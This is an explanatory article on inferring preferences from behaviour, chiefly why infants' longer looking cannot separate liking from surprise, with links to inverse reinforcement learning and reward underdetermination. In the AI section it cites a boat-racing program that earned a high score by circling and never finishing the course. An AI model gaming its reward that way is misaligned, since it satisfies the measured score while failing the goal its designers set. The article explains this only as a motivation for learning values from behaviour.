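# Inferring preferences from behaviour: why looking time cannot separate preference from surprise

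## What it means to infer a preference from behaviour

Inferring a preference from behaviour means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Psychologists try to do this with infants, animal researchers with monkeys and dogs, economists with car owners, and computer scientists with the people whose wishes a machine should serve. The observer sees actions and has to guess the mental states behind them, and more than one mental state could usually explain the same action.

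In a hypothetical experiment, a nine-month-old infant watches a woman give two toys to one puppet and none to the other. The infant looks at the result for 12 seconds before turning away. When the woman instead gives each puppet one toy, the infant looks for 8 seconds. The infant may have looked longer at the unequal scene because it liked that scene better, or because it expected the woman to share equally and was surprised when she didn't.

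The 12 and the 8 are invented, but the scene closely follows a real experiment. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019) had an experimenter divide two cookies between two penguin puppets. Each infant saw only one division, so the comparison was between groups. Infants who saw one penguin get both cookies looked longer than infants who saw an even split, and the researchers concluded that 9-month-olds expect fair division. To test whether infants simply like lopsided displays, they also ran a version with motionless penguins.

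The two readings have very different implications for the infant's values. If the infant likes the unequal scene, it finds something attractive in inequality, or at least in how it looks. If it is surprised, it expected people to share differently, but that alone does not show whether it would welcome being wrong. One infant might want the puppets to get equal amounts, expect that they will, and stare at the unequal scene because it is surprised. Another might have no expectation and enjoy watching one puppet get everything. These infants have opposed values, but both could look at the unequal scene for 12 seconds and the equal one for 8.

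An infant could correctly expect people to share equally, and like fairness, without holding a moral view. In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) review evidence that infants look longer at unequal sharing and tend to choose fair agents by hand. But they warn against confusing these expectations and preferences with a sense that people ought to share equally.

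### Three unknowns behind one act

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An expectation is what the agent thinks is likely, whether or not the agent wants it. Surprise is the mismatch between what the agent expected and what it observed. It can be pleasant, as when a commuter expects a traffic jam and finds an empty road.

Suppose a commuter takes the longer of two roads to work every morning. She may like the view, or she may not care about it but believe that the short road is jammed at that hour. Or she may have settled on the long road years ago and no longer think about it. An observer does not know what she wants, what she expects, or how the two together produce her behaviour, and a guess about any one of these depends on guesses about the others. Knowing that she believes the short road is clear would make the view a better explanation, but only if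 the observer also assumes that she is still choosing between the roads.

In economics and computer science, a reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is to the agent, for example by subtracting points for each minute in traffic and adding points for scenery. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, or how probably, such as taking the long road on weekdays and the short one on Sundays. An observer who watches the commuter on enough mornings can learn her policy but cannot see her reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a branch of economics that aims to work backwards from the policy to the preferences and beliefs that generated it. They also report what they believe to be the largest published application of the machine-learning version, which used 110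 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Work of this kind handles the third unknown by assuming that people choose, at least roughly, what serves them best given what they believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call that third unknown the planner. It is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. Psychologists speak instead of a linking assumption, a claim about how a hidden state such as wanting or expecting produces the behaviour that the experimenter measures. Two examples are "infants look longer at what they did not expect" and "infants look longer at what they like". Given the looking times of 12 and 8, the first assumption implies that infants expect equal sharing,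 while the second implies that they like unequal sharing.

Researchers do not always acknowledge that they are assuming what longer looking means. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* describes the standard looking-time measures as ones "where longer looking indicates surprise at an unexpected event", which makes the conclusion part of the description of the method. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the same interpretation with more care. They accept that other processes, such as a preference for familiar things or a perceptual bias, can also affect looking, and they ask researchers to consider those alternatives before concluding that an infant has an expectation.

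Liking is a poor default explanation for attention. A commuter driving home slows down to stare at a crash on the far side of the road. She may want to know whether anyone is hurt or whether wreckage lies in her own lane, or she may be unable to look away from something so unlike the rest of the drive. An observer who knew only how long she looked at each thing, and took longer looking to mean stronger liking, would conclude that she liked the crash more than any other view on her route. Other drivers avoid that mistake because of what they already know about people and crashes, none of which comes from timing her gaze.

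Aslin (2007), in *What's in a look?*, uses an election-night scene to illustrate a many-to-one mapping problem, in which many hidden causes contribute to a single measurement. A security guard, a politician's husband and a member of the opposing party all wear eye-trackers as the politician walks to the microphone. At first all three follow her face for equally long. Then the guard starts scanning the people around her, while the husband and the opponent keep watching her in much the same way. The husband wants to share her joy at winning, and the opponent wants to pick up something useful for the next election. The recordings are easy to interpret for anyone who knows who the three people are, but without that knowledge the husband's and the opponent's look alike.

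Research on animals has the same problem. Wilson, Bethell and Nawroth (2023) point out in *The use of gaze to study cognition* that researchers have taken longer looking as a sign of preference, interest, novelty, surprise or anxiety. Which interpretation a paper reports depends largely on the kind of experiment. An animal that looks longer at pictures of strangers may find them new, threatening or attractive.

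Threat could also explain where infants look in the sharing scene. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which 15-month-olds saw photographs of a fair and an unfair distributor while a voice spoke words of praise. The infants looked longer at the unfair one, perhaps partly because they tend to watch people who behave badly. An infant with that tendency would be watching the unfair woman somewhat as the commuter watches the crash.

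### Why more data may not help

Some doubts about the 12 and the 8 concern chance rather than what looking means. The infant may have been tired on the second occasion, or a sound may have made it turn away early. This chance variation is noise, and it averages out when enough infants are tested in the same way. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues tested only ten infants for each combination of scene and condition, then repeated the experiment in varied forms and pooled the results. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies, covering 1,899 infants in total.

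Suppose a laboratory tests a million infants and finds that they look at the unequal scene for 12.00 seconds on average and at the equal one for 8.00. With a sample that large, the difference is clearly not due to noise. But the result doesn't help anyone decide whether the infants like the unequal scene or are surprised by it, because both would account for these results equally well. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well.

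Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows a person's entire policy and can predict every act. Even this observer cannot deduce what the person wants, because for any proposed reward function, some planner (a mapping from rewards to behaviour) would produce exactly the behaviour observed. Many of those planners would be absurd as descriptions of a human being, but judging them absurd already requires assumptions about how people work. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that inference from behaviour alone is underdetermined unless the observer assumes a correct mapping from rewards to behaviour. An incorrect mapping can produce an equally definite answer, which may show no sign of being wrong.

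Economists and statisticians separate the two problems by asking whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation, given stated assumptions. This is the question of identification, and it sets noise aside by assuming the observer has all the data there could be. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this idea to machines that learn from people's stated comparisons between two courses of action. Under its definition, a model of how people make such comparisons is identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of them contains enough information to infer a reward function behaviourally equivalent to the true one. Equivalence is the right standard because the exact numbers don't matter. Doubling all the points in the commuter's reward function, for example, would not change which road she ranks first. Ambiguity does harm when the remaining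 candidates rank the options differently, as with the two imagined infants.

What can be identified depends on both the data and the assumptions. Looking times alone do not identify whether the infant likes unequal sharing. If we assume that infants look longer only at what they did not expect, the same looking times identify what the infant expected, but still reveal nothing about liking. A different kind of observation, such as which of two puppets the infant reaches for, may identify liking, but only under the further linking assumption that reaching expresses liking.

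### The infant's preference and the one it attributes

Experiments also measure infants' views about what other agents want. The clearest case is an influential experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, described in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2015). Infants watched a circle with eyes try to climb a hill while one shape, the helper, pushed it up and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. The researchers then measured which shape the infants reached for, and whether they looked longer when the circle later moved towards the hinderer. Infants of 6 and of 10 months tended to reach for the helper, but only the 10-month-olds looked longer when the circle approached the hinderer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the older infants were surprised because they had expected the circle to prefer the helper.

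Reaching here represents the infant's own preference, while looking represents the preference the infant attributes to the circle. These preferences can differ, since a person can dislike someone and still know that others like him. Lee and colleagues tested looking in 12-month-olds, with eight infants in each group. Those who saw the circle approach the hinderer watched for about 27 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who saw it approach the helper. The difference disappeared at that age when the helper had tried to help and failed.

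These looking times are ambiguous in the same way as the sharing scene. The psychologist infers from a long look that the infant has inferred a preference from the circle's history, but this follows only if the infant looked longer because it was surprised. An infant that found the meeting with the hinderer alarming might look just as long. The reaching result is now in doubt for a different reason. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a coordinated replication across many laboratories, found evidence against a preference for the helper in the hill scene and concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop.

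### Why anyone needs the inference

Researchers can ask adults what they prefer, but infants cannot answer. Kunin and colleagues note that infants are born with open eyes but can otherwise move in few ways. Experimenters therefore have little to measure besides looking, which is why so much of the field relies on it. Animals cannot answer either, and a keeper who mistakes a fearful stare for interest may give the animal more of what frightens it. Even adults often have no ready answer. Few of the drivers who made those 110 million trips could say how many minutes of delay a pleasant view is worth to them.

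Inferring preferences from behaviour also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals for making AI systems act in line with human values rely on learning those values from what people do. Writing the reward function by hand has often gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a boat-racing game in which a program earned a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead infers the reward function from human behaviour.

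If the machine only had to copy people in familiar situations, it could learn their policy without inferring their preferences. It needs their preferences when it has to do better than they do, or act where nobody has acted before. Economists have a similar problem when they predict how people will respond to a new tax rate. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past purchases alone could not show how people would respond to a much lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes. Two reward functions that agree on every act observed so far can recommend different acts in a new situation. A machine that had to hand out toys on behalf of the two imagined infants would have to treat them differently, even though their looking times are the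 same.

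## What makes an infant look longer

Researchers measure looking time in three main ways. They can show an infant two pictures side by side, show it one picture until it loses interest and then change the picture, or show it an event that an adult would find odd or impossible, such as a penguin puppet getting both cookies. A long look is evidence of something different in each case, so a 12-second look is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

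### Two pictures side by side

The American psychologist Robert Fantz established the side-by-side procedure, usually called preferential looking, around 1960. An infant faces two pictures while an observer notes which one it looks at and for how long. The experimenter swaps the pictures between left and right, because an infant that tends to look left would otherwise appear to favour whichever picture was there. The measure is each picture's share of the looking time.

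In 1959 Fantz and J. M. Ordy published an eyesight test for infants under six months. Such a test can pair a striped card with a plain grey one of the same overall brightness. If infants keep looking longer at the stripes, they must be able to see them. The experimenter then makes the stripes finer until infants look at both cards equally, which suggests that they can no longer see the stripes.

An infant that looks longer at one card can tell the two apart, but one that looks equally at both may either see no difference or find them equally worth watching. Researchers can use the test without deciding whether the infant likes stripes, because sharp edges may hold its gaze whether it likes them or not. They call the result a "visual preference", but they mean only that the infant looked longer at one card.

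A side-by-side display can also test memory. In *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, Karni, Mattar and colleagues describe a version in which infants repeatedly see one picture, each time next to a different new one. If their looking shifts towards the new pictures, they must recognise the repeated one. Fantz reported this shift in 1964.

### Habituation, then something new

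In a habituation experiment, the infant sees one display at a time. The experimenter repeats the same display until the infant has largely lost interest, then shows a different one and measures whether the infant looks longer again.

*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used exact rules for ending each trial and the habituation phase. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two consecutive seconds after looking for at least five, or when it had looked for 60 seconds in total. An infant counted as habituated once its total looking time over three consecutive trials was half or less of its total over the first three. For example, an infant that looked for 30, 25 and 20 seconds on the first three trials would need three consecutive trials totalling 37.5 seconds or less. After nine trials, Baillargeon moved on to the test even if the infant had not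 met this criterion.

This procedure can reveal how infants see an ambiguous scene. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, habituated four-month-olds to an object whose top and bottom were visible while a nearer object hid its middle. Adults tend to see one long object, though it could just as well be two short ones. The researchers then removed the nearer object and showed either a complete object or two pieces with a gap between them. An infant that had seen one long object should find the two pieces less familiar and look at them longer. The infants' looking times suggested that they did see a single connected object, provided its two ends had moved together.

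Longer looking here indicates that the infant remembers the old display and notices the difference. Margoni and colleagues explain that in a typical experiment, infants look equally long at each display when they see it on its own, so any difference at the end must come from the repetition. This also mostly rules out liking as the explanation, because infants who found one display more attractive would look longer at it whichever display they had seen first.

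### The rotating screen

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation in the 1980s, during a dispute about what infants understand about hidden objects. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that infants under about nine months do not understand that an object still exists when they can't see it. His main evidence was that they don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. But an infant has to lift the cloth and then grasp the toy, and infants of that age are poor at combining two actions. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman looked for a test that required no reaching.

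Twenty-one infants took part, aged between 4 months 24 days and 5 months 26 days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen that was hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The screen started flat on the floor, pointing towards the infant, then turned 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and came back. It repeated this movement, with nothing in its way, until the infant habituated.

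An experimenter then placed a box behind the screen, in its path. The infant could see the box until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, reached the box, stopped and came back. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, then came back to reveal the box in its original place. The researchers created this illusion with two identical screens and a one-way mirror. At 120 degrees they switched the lights, so that the infant saw a screen with no box behind it. They also switched the lights during habituation so that the flicker would not be new in the test.

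In the impossible event, the screen repeated the movement that the infants had already watched until they lost interest, while in the possible event it made a new, shorter movement. Infants who had forgotten the hidden box should have looked longer at the possible event, but the infants in the study looked longer at the impossible one. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants knew the box was still there, expected the screen to stop against it, and were surprised or puzzled when it didn't.

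Infants might instead have looked longer because they liked watching a screen swing all the way over more than watching one turn back early. To check this, the researchers ran a control experiment with the box beside the screen, out of its path, so that neither movement was impossible. If infants preferred the full swing, they should have looked longer at it here too, but the difference in looking disappeared.

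Baillargeon later pointed out that infants in this control might have looked equally long at the two movements because they were staring at the box and ignoring the screen. The order of the movements had affected how long infants looked, which suggests they weren't only staring at the box, but in her 1987 experiment she avoided the problem by removing the box from the control. She tested 24 infants with an average age of four and a half months, half with the box and half without. Infants looked longer at the full rotation than at one that stopped at 112 degrees when the box was in the way, but equally long at both when there was no box. Among infants of three and a half months, only those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event.

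Researchers at first treated this method as an extension of habituation, but Margoni and colleagues describe how the two diverged. A test of novelty needs earlier trials, because an infant that has seen neither of two pictures has no reason to find one more familiar. But an infant may already have expectations about objects when it arrives at the laboratory. In a 1993 experiment by Needham and Baillargeon, infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and in both cases the box stayed where it was. The infants looked longer at the box in mid-air, even without earlier trials. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

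Infants can also form the expectation from earlier trials. Kotovsky and Baillargeon showed 11-month-olds a medium-sized cylinder rolling down a ramp and knocking a toy bug halfway along a track. The infants then saw either a small or a large cylinder send the bug all the way to the end, and they looked longer if it was the small one. Infants who had first seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end looked equally long in both cases. Under the violation-of-expectation reading, infants in the first group had worked out roughly how far a small cylinder should push the bug.

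### When infants look longer at what they know

Some researchers doubt that infants in the rotating-screen experiment were thinking about the box. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) divided 36 infants into groups and habituated each group to a different event. One group saw the screen turn 180 degrees with nothing behind it, another saw it turn 120 degrees up to a block, and another saw it turn 180 degrees, seemingly through the block. All the infants then saw these three events and a 120-degree turn with no block. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that what was new and what was familiar to each infant determined how long it looked.

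The familiarity explanation depends on infants sometimes looking longer at familiar things. An infant that hadn't finished taking in the 180-degree rotation might want to see more of it, and so look longer at the impossible event, which contains that rotation, without thinking about the hidden box. But the infants in the 1987 control had also habituated to the full rotation, and they showed no extra interest in it when there was no box. Someone who favours the familiarity explanation would have to add that the box made the scene harder to take in. The explanation also doesn't obviously apply to the box in mid-air, which infants saw without any habituation.

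Hunter and Ames proposed in 1988 that an infant moves from a familiarity preference to a novelty preference as it learns about a picture. They called this learning encoding, which roughly means building up a memory of what the picture is like. An infant that has partly encoded a picture looks at it longer than at a completely new one because it still has more to learn about it. Once the infant has finished encoding the picture, a new one offers more to learn, so the infant looks longer at the new one. A plot of the infant's response to one picture against the time spent with it would rise and then fall.

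Where an infant is on this curve depends on exposure, age and complexity. Older infants encode faster, so they reach the switch sooner, while a complicated picture delays it. After 20 seconds with a simple pattern, a ten-month-old might already prefer to look at something else, but a five-month-old might still look longer at the pattern. A very intricate pattern might keep both looking at it.

Hunter and Ames's account is plausible, but it makes unexpected results easy to explain away. Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts*, give the example of a 2009 study in which Johnson and colleagues tested whether infants could learn abstract rules. Eight-month-olds looked longer at what was new in one condition, 11-month-olds looked longer at what was familiar in three others, and four conditions showed no significant difference.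 The older infants should have been further along the curve. After seeing the results, Johnson and colleagues suggested that some rules were more complex than others and that older children encode faster. They may have been right, but Hunter and Ames gave no way of measuring whether an infant has finished encoding, so a researcher can place almost any result somewhere on the curve.

Raz and colleagues tested the prediction directly by controlling how much children saw. In one experiment, 64 children aged three to five watched animated creatures on a laptop and pressed a key whenever they wanted to move on. The same creature usually appeared six times in a row, but sometimes a different one replaced it on the second, fourth or sixth turn. If a little exposure makes a familiar thing more attractive, children should have watched the old creature longer on the second turn, but they watched the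 new one longer.

In the infant version, 66 infants between 7 and 10 months old watched animated animals over video calls. Each infant saw an animal between zero and nine times, for five seconds each time, and then saw either that animal again or a different one until the infant looked away. Every infant was tested after several different amounts of exposure, so the researchers could compare each infant's looking times with its own. The infants lost interest in repeated animals and, after enough repetition, looked longer at new ones, but they never showed a familiarity preference. Two earlier attempts with the creatures from the preschool experiment had produced no reliable effects, so the choice of pictures clearly matters.

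Other researchers have found the predicted switch. Karni and colleagues cite Roder and colleagues (2000), who paired one repeated picture with a series of new ones and found that infants favoured the familiar picture early on and the new ones later. They also cite experiments on forgetting, in which infants who had habituated to something looked longer at new things when tested soon afterwards, but went back to looking longer at the old one after delays of up to three months. Familiarity preferences therefore probably exist, though limited exposure does not reliably produce them.

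### Looking as a way of gathering information

Researchers have begun to replace the vague notion of encoding with quantities that they can calculate. RANCH, a model that Cao, Raz and colleagues introduced in 2022, represents an infant as a learner taking a series of glimpses. The learner uses them to estimate the general appearance of what it is looking at, such as what this kind of animal looks like. Each glimpse is noisy, so the learner needs more than one, and it updates its estimate after each. It then compares how much it expects to learn from another glimpse with how much it expects to learn from looking at something else. When it expects to learn more elsewhere, it tends to look away.

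Expected information gain is different from surprise. A common measure of surprise depends on how probable the learner thought an event was before it happened:

surprise = −log p(event)

The less probable the event, the higher the number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit. Expected information gain looks ahead instead. Write θ for whatever the learner is trying to estimate and x for the next observation:

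expected information gain = Σ p(x) · D( p(θ given x) ‖ p(θ) ), summed over every possible x

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's beliefs about θ would change if it saw x. The learner doesn't yet know which x it will see, so it weights each possible change by the probability of that x.

Suppose an infant watches a lamp that flashes either red or blue, and the learner in the model wants to know how often it flashes blue. The two measures can come apart completely:

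| What the learner knows about the lamp | Surprise if the next flash is blue | Expected information gain from the next flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: every proportion of blue is equally likely | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| It has seen five red and five blue flashes | 1 bit | 0.06 bits |
| It is certain that half the flashes are blue | 1 bit | 0 |
| It is certain that one flash in a hundred is blue | 6.6 bits | 0 |

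A learner that sought surprise would watch the half-and-half lamp forever, because every flash is as surprising as the last. A learner that sought information would lose interest as it worked out the proportion. It would also ignore the rare blue flash, since it already knew that such flashes happen now and then. If infants expect the box to block the screen, the screen's impossible rotation would interest both kinds of learner, because it is improbable given what infants believe about solid objects and gives them reason to revise those beliefs or look for an explanation.

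In 2012, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin showed infants a stream of events and used a model to calculate how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner. According to Raz and colleagues, infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, and looked longest at events in between. Researchers call this the Goldilocks effect. It is a problem for treating looking time as a direct measure of surprise, although this experiment was very different from the one with the rotating screen.

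The RANCH model closely matched how long adults looked at a series of creatures when they moved through it at their own pace, including their falling interest in repeated creatures and renewed interest in new ones. The model never predicts a familiarity preference, because each glimpse of a creature leaves less to learn about it, so there is always more to learn from a new creature than from an old one. Preschoolers' and infants' looking suggested the same pattern.

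Karni and colleagues, in work published in 2025 and led from Princeton University, wanted to explain why looking might nevertheless rise before it falls. They argue that information about a picture is only useful if the infant will meet that picture again. The value of looking is then a product:

value of looking = gain × need

Gain is the expected information gain, and need is how often the learner expects to see the picture in future. Gain falls with every exposure, but need rises, because something that has turned up often will probably turn up again. In the simplified version of the model, the learner adds one to the number of times each picture has appeared, then estimates a picture's chance of appearing next as its share of the total.

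Suppose, for example, that an infant is repeatedly shown only one of ten possible pictures and is learning a single yes-or-no feature of it. Before the first exposure, need is 1/10 and gain is 0.28 bits, which multiply to give a value of 0.028. After three exposures, need has risen to 4/13 and gain has fallen to about 0.125 bits, so the value rises to about 0.038. After 20 exposures, need is 21/30 but gain is only about 0.03 bits, so the value drops to 0.022. Karni and colleagues give a new picture a constant value, which here would be 0.028. The infant would look longer at the familiar picture after three exposures and at the new one after 20.

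The switch depends heavily on that constant. Under the same formula for need, a new picture's own chance of appearing next would fall to 1/30 after 20 exposures to the other one. In this small example, the new picture would never catch up, and the infant would keep looking at the familiar one.

Karni and colleagues ran simulations rather than collecting new data. The simulated curves have the same shape as earlier results, including the Goldilocks effect, the switch found by Roder and colleagues, and the return to familiar things after forgetting. The model also reproduces Hunter and Ames's claim about complexity, because a picture with more features takes longer to learn. The effect of age fits less easily. Older infants might expect a longer future and sort pictures more finely, but in the model both changes would slow the switch. The researchers suspect that older infants' faster learning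 outweighs both changes.

The infants who showed no familiarity preference are another difficulty for the model. Karni and colleagues suggest that the preference depends on how often an infant encounters a picture, and that experiments with one long exposure may miss it. This doesn't obviously explain the result here, because Raz and colleagues gave infants repeated encounters by opening and closing a curtain around each five-second appearance of the animal. A more promising suggestion from Karni and colleagues is that infants' looking varies so much that an experiment could easily miss a brief preference for the familiar.

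None of these models includes liking; the infant's only goal is to learn, perhaps for the sake of later rewards. Karni and colleagues acknowledge that some things, such as faces, family members and food, are more valuable to learn about than others, but their model treats all pictures as equally valuable to learn about. A good fit between such a model and infants' looking shows that curiosity could produce the pattern, but not that the infants had no favourites among the pictures.

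### New sights and unexpected events across 76 studies

If infants look longer at anything visually new, violation-of-expectation experiments may only measure visual novelty. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this by measuring the effects of visual novelty and violated expectations in the same experiments. Their meta-analysis covers 76 studies of infants aged 3 to 12 months, drawn from 28 published and five unpublished papers. All the studies concern basic expectations about objects and agents, for instance that a ball will fall without support or that someone will take a direct path to a goal.

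The researchers took the average looking time from each study on three trials in a row: the last trial before the test, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. The expected event always included some visual change, such as a ball rolling along a new platform. They measured the effect of perceptual novelty by subtracting looking time on the last trial before the test from looking time at the expected event. They measured the effect of unexpectedness by subtracting looking time at the expected event from looking time at the unexpected one. They only included studies in which the unexpected event was no more visually novel than the expected one, so visual novelty could not easily inflate the unexpectedness effect.

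On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at visually new events than at those they had grown used to. The standardised effects, which divide a difference by the usual spread in looking times, were modest at 0.290 for unexpectedness and 0.239 for perceptual novelty, and did not differ significantly. Infants looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies, and at the visually new one in 49.

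The two effects had different predictors. Perceptual novelty had a larger effect in experiments that habituated infants fully than in those that showed a fixed number of trials. The effect of unexpectedness did not differ significantly between these designs, but it was smaller in studies of older infants. Age made no significant difference to the effect of perceptual novelty. Because both effects depend on the same looking time for the expected event, Kunin and colleagues also estimated them together in one model and found the same pattern.

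The researchers consider data from individual infants their strongest evidence. Infants who habituated faster went on to look more at visually new events, but not at unexpected ones. If both effects came from a single reaction to new sights, habituation speed would probably predict both. The result for age is weaker evidence because experimenters may show younger infants simpler events, so a smaller effect in older infants doesn't necessarily mean that they are less easily surprised.

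Journals may also be more willing to publish experiments in which infants looked longer at the unexpected event, though the evidence for this is mixed. In one test, less precise studies tended to report larger unexpectedness effects, a common sign that small or negative results are missing, but another test showed no significant bias. Two ways of correcting for missing results reduced the effect from 0.290 to 0.166 and 0.228, both still clearly above zero. The analysis also left out several papers that reported longer looking at familiar or expected events, because they lacked the necessary figures.

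The meta-analysis makes it hard to dismiss violation-of-expectation results as noise or as a simple reaction to new sights. Unexpectedness and visual novelty seem to affect looking time separately, at least in experiments about objects and simple actions. But Kunin and colleagues did not measure liking. An infant who looked longer because it enjoyed seeing a ball hang in mid-air would have added to the unexpectedness effect just as a surprised infant would.

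## Why the same longer look fits preference and surprise

A little arithmetic shows why one long look fits both readings. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an infant's looking time is the sum of three parts:

looking = baseline + a × liking + b × surprise

The baseline is how many seconds the infant would watch any scene of this kind. Liking and surprise are scores for one particular scene, where a is the number of seconds each point of liking adds and b is the number each point of surprise adds. Choosing values for a and b means making a linking assumption. Nobody has measured these numbers. Real looking time is probably not a simple sum, but a more realistic formula would usually have even more unknowns.

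In the invented toy-sharing experiment, the infant looked at the unequal scene for 12 seconds and at the equal one for 8. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline and leaves a single equation:

a × (difference in liking) + b × (difference in surprise) = 4

Each difference is the score for the unequal scene minus the score for the equal one. Very different infants satisfy the equation:

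| a | b | Difference in liking | Difference in surprise | What the infant is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Likes unequal sharing and finds neither scene more surprising |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Has no favourite, but expected equal sharing |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Dislikes unequal sharing and strongly expected equal sharing |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | Has no favourite, and expected unequal sharing |

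An infant can therefore look longer at a scene it dislikes than at one it likes, if the first is surprising enough. A researcher who took the longer look as a sign of liking would then conclude that the infant preferred the scene it disliked.

When a and b are both 2, the difference in surprise only has to equal 2 minus the difference in liking. An infant that liked unequal sharing 10 points more than equal sharing would also fit the looking times, as long as it found unequal sharing 8 points less surprising. So even a researcher who knew a and b exactly could not tell which scene the infant preferred.

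In the last row, b is negative, so surprise shortens looking. This is the familiarity preference Hunter and Ames described. The infant expected one puppet to get both toys and looked longer because the scene matched its expectation. Its looking times are the same as those of an infant who expected the opposite.

Testing more infants would not change the equation, and their average could combine infants who enjoy the unequal scene with infants who are surprised by it. Repeating the scenes doesn't help much either. Repetition would separate surprise from liking if surprise faded and liking lasted, but that is another assumption about infants, and they can get bored with things they like.

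Adding more scenes does not solve the problem by itself either. Each new scene adds one equation and two unknowns: how much the infant likes it and how surprising the infant finds it. With ten scenes, a researcher has nine differences in looking time and 20 unknowns, including a and b. To make progress, the researcher needs some outside reason to think that two scenes differ in surprise but not in liking, or the other way round.

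Equal looking times are ambiguous too. If a and b are both 2, an infant that dislikes the unequal scene by 2 points and is 2 points more surprised by it will look at both scenes equally. A researcher could easily conclude that the infant had not noticed any difference between them.

### A long look as liking

Hamlin's research group has interpreted longer looking both as preference and as surprise, in experiments that use the same hill. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010) interpreted it as preference in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations*. Twelve infants watched one wooden block help a climber, which had eyes, up the hill and another push it down. An experimenter then held the blocks side by side for 30 seconds. On average, the infants looked at the helper for 13.12 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.22.

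Another twelve infants saw similar pushes, but the circle had no eyes and never moved by itself. They looked for 7.89 seconds at the block that had pushed it up and for 10.93 seconds at the other block, but the difference was not reliable. This makes it unlikely that infants simply like things that go uphill.

Hamlin and colleagues measured looking because three-month-olds can't reach reliably. They acknowledged that infants may look longer at something for many reasons besides liking it, so they checked old recordings of six-month-olds choosing between the same characters. All eleven infants reached for the helper, and ten had looked longer at it before reaching. Since none chose the hinderer, we can't tell from the recordings whether an infant that preferred the hinderer would have looked longer at it. Infants may also look at whatever they are about to grab.

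In a second experiment, the researchers paired each character with a neutral one that moved along the hill without touching the climber. Infants looked at the neutral character for 12.32 seconds and at the hinderer for 2.86 seconds, but they looked about equally at the neutral character and the helper. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that three-month-olds dislike hinderers but are not yet especially drawn to helpers.

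Liking is a reasonable explanation here because nothing unexpected happened while the infants were looking at the two blocks. An infant might keep watching a character because it had behaved oddly earlier, but that would mean the infants in the second experiment found a bystander much odder than a bully.

The researchers still had to assume that infants look away from what they dislike, and others have assumed the opposite. *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* (Meristo and Surian, 2014) cites the same experiment as evidence that young infants tend to attend to antisocial characters. If they do, a longer look would be a negative response, as when a driver stares at a crash. The three-month-olds looked less at the antisocial character, although older infants may differ.

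In *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, Tan and Hamlin (2021) repeated the test with an eye-tracker and an animated hill. They registered their sample size, procedure and analysis before the experiment, which limits how far researchers can adjust a study to suit its results. The 34 five-month-olds showed no overall preference after six videos, but looked longer at the helper after twelve. Infants saw the helper and the hinderer equally often, so a simple preference for new or familiar characters can't explain the difference.

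Infants whose looking suggested that they understood the climber's goal also tended to look longer at the helper. This supports the view that they were responding to help and not just to movement. It doesn't show whether they looked longer because they liked the helper or because they found it more interesting, since either would require understanding the climber's goal.

### A long look as surprise at someone else's choice

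When researchers want to know what an infant thinks another person prefers, they usually interpret a long look as surprise. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places. Infants looked longer when the hand took its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. Woodward concluded that the infants had understood the reach as directed at a particular toy, and so were more struck by a change of toy than by a change of path.

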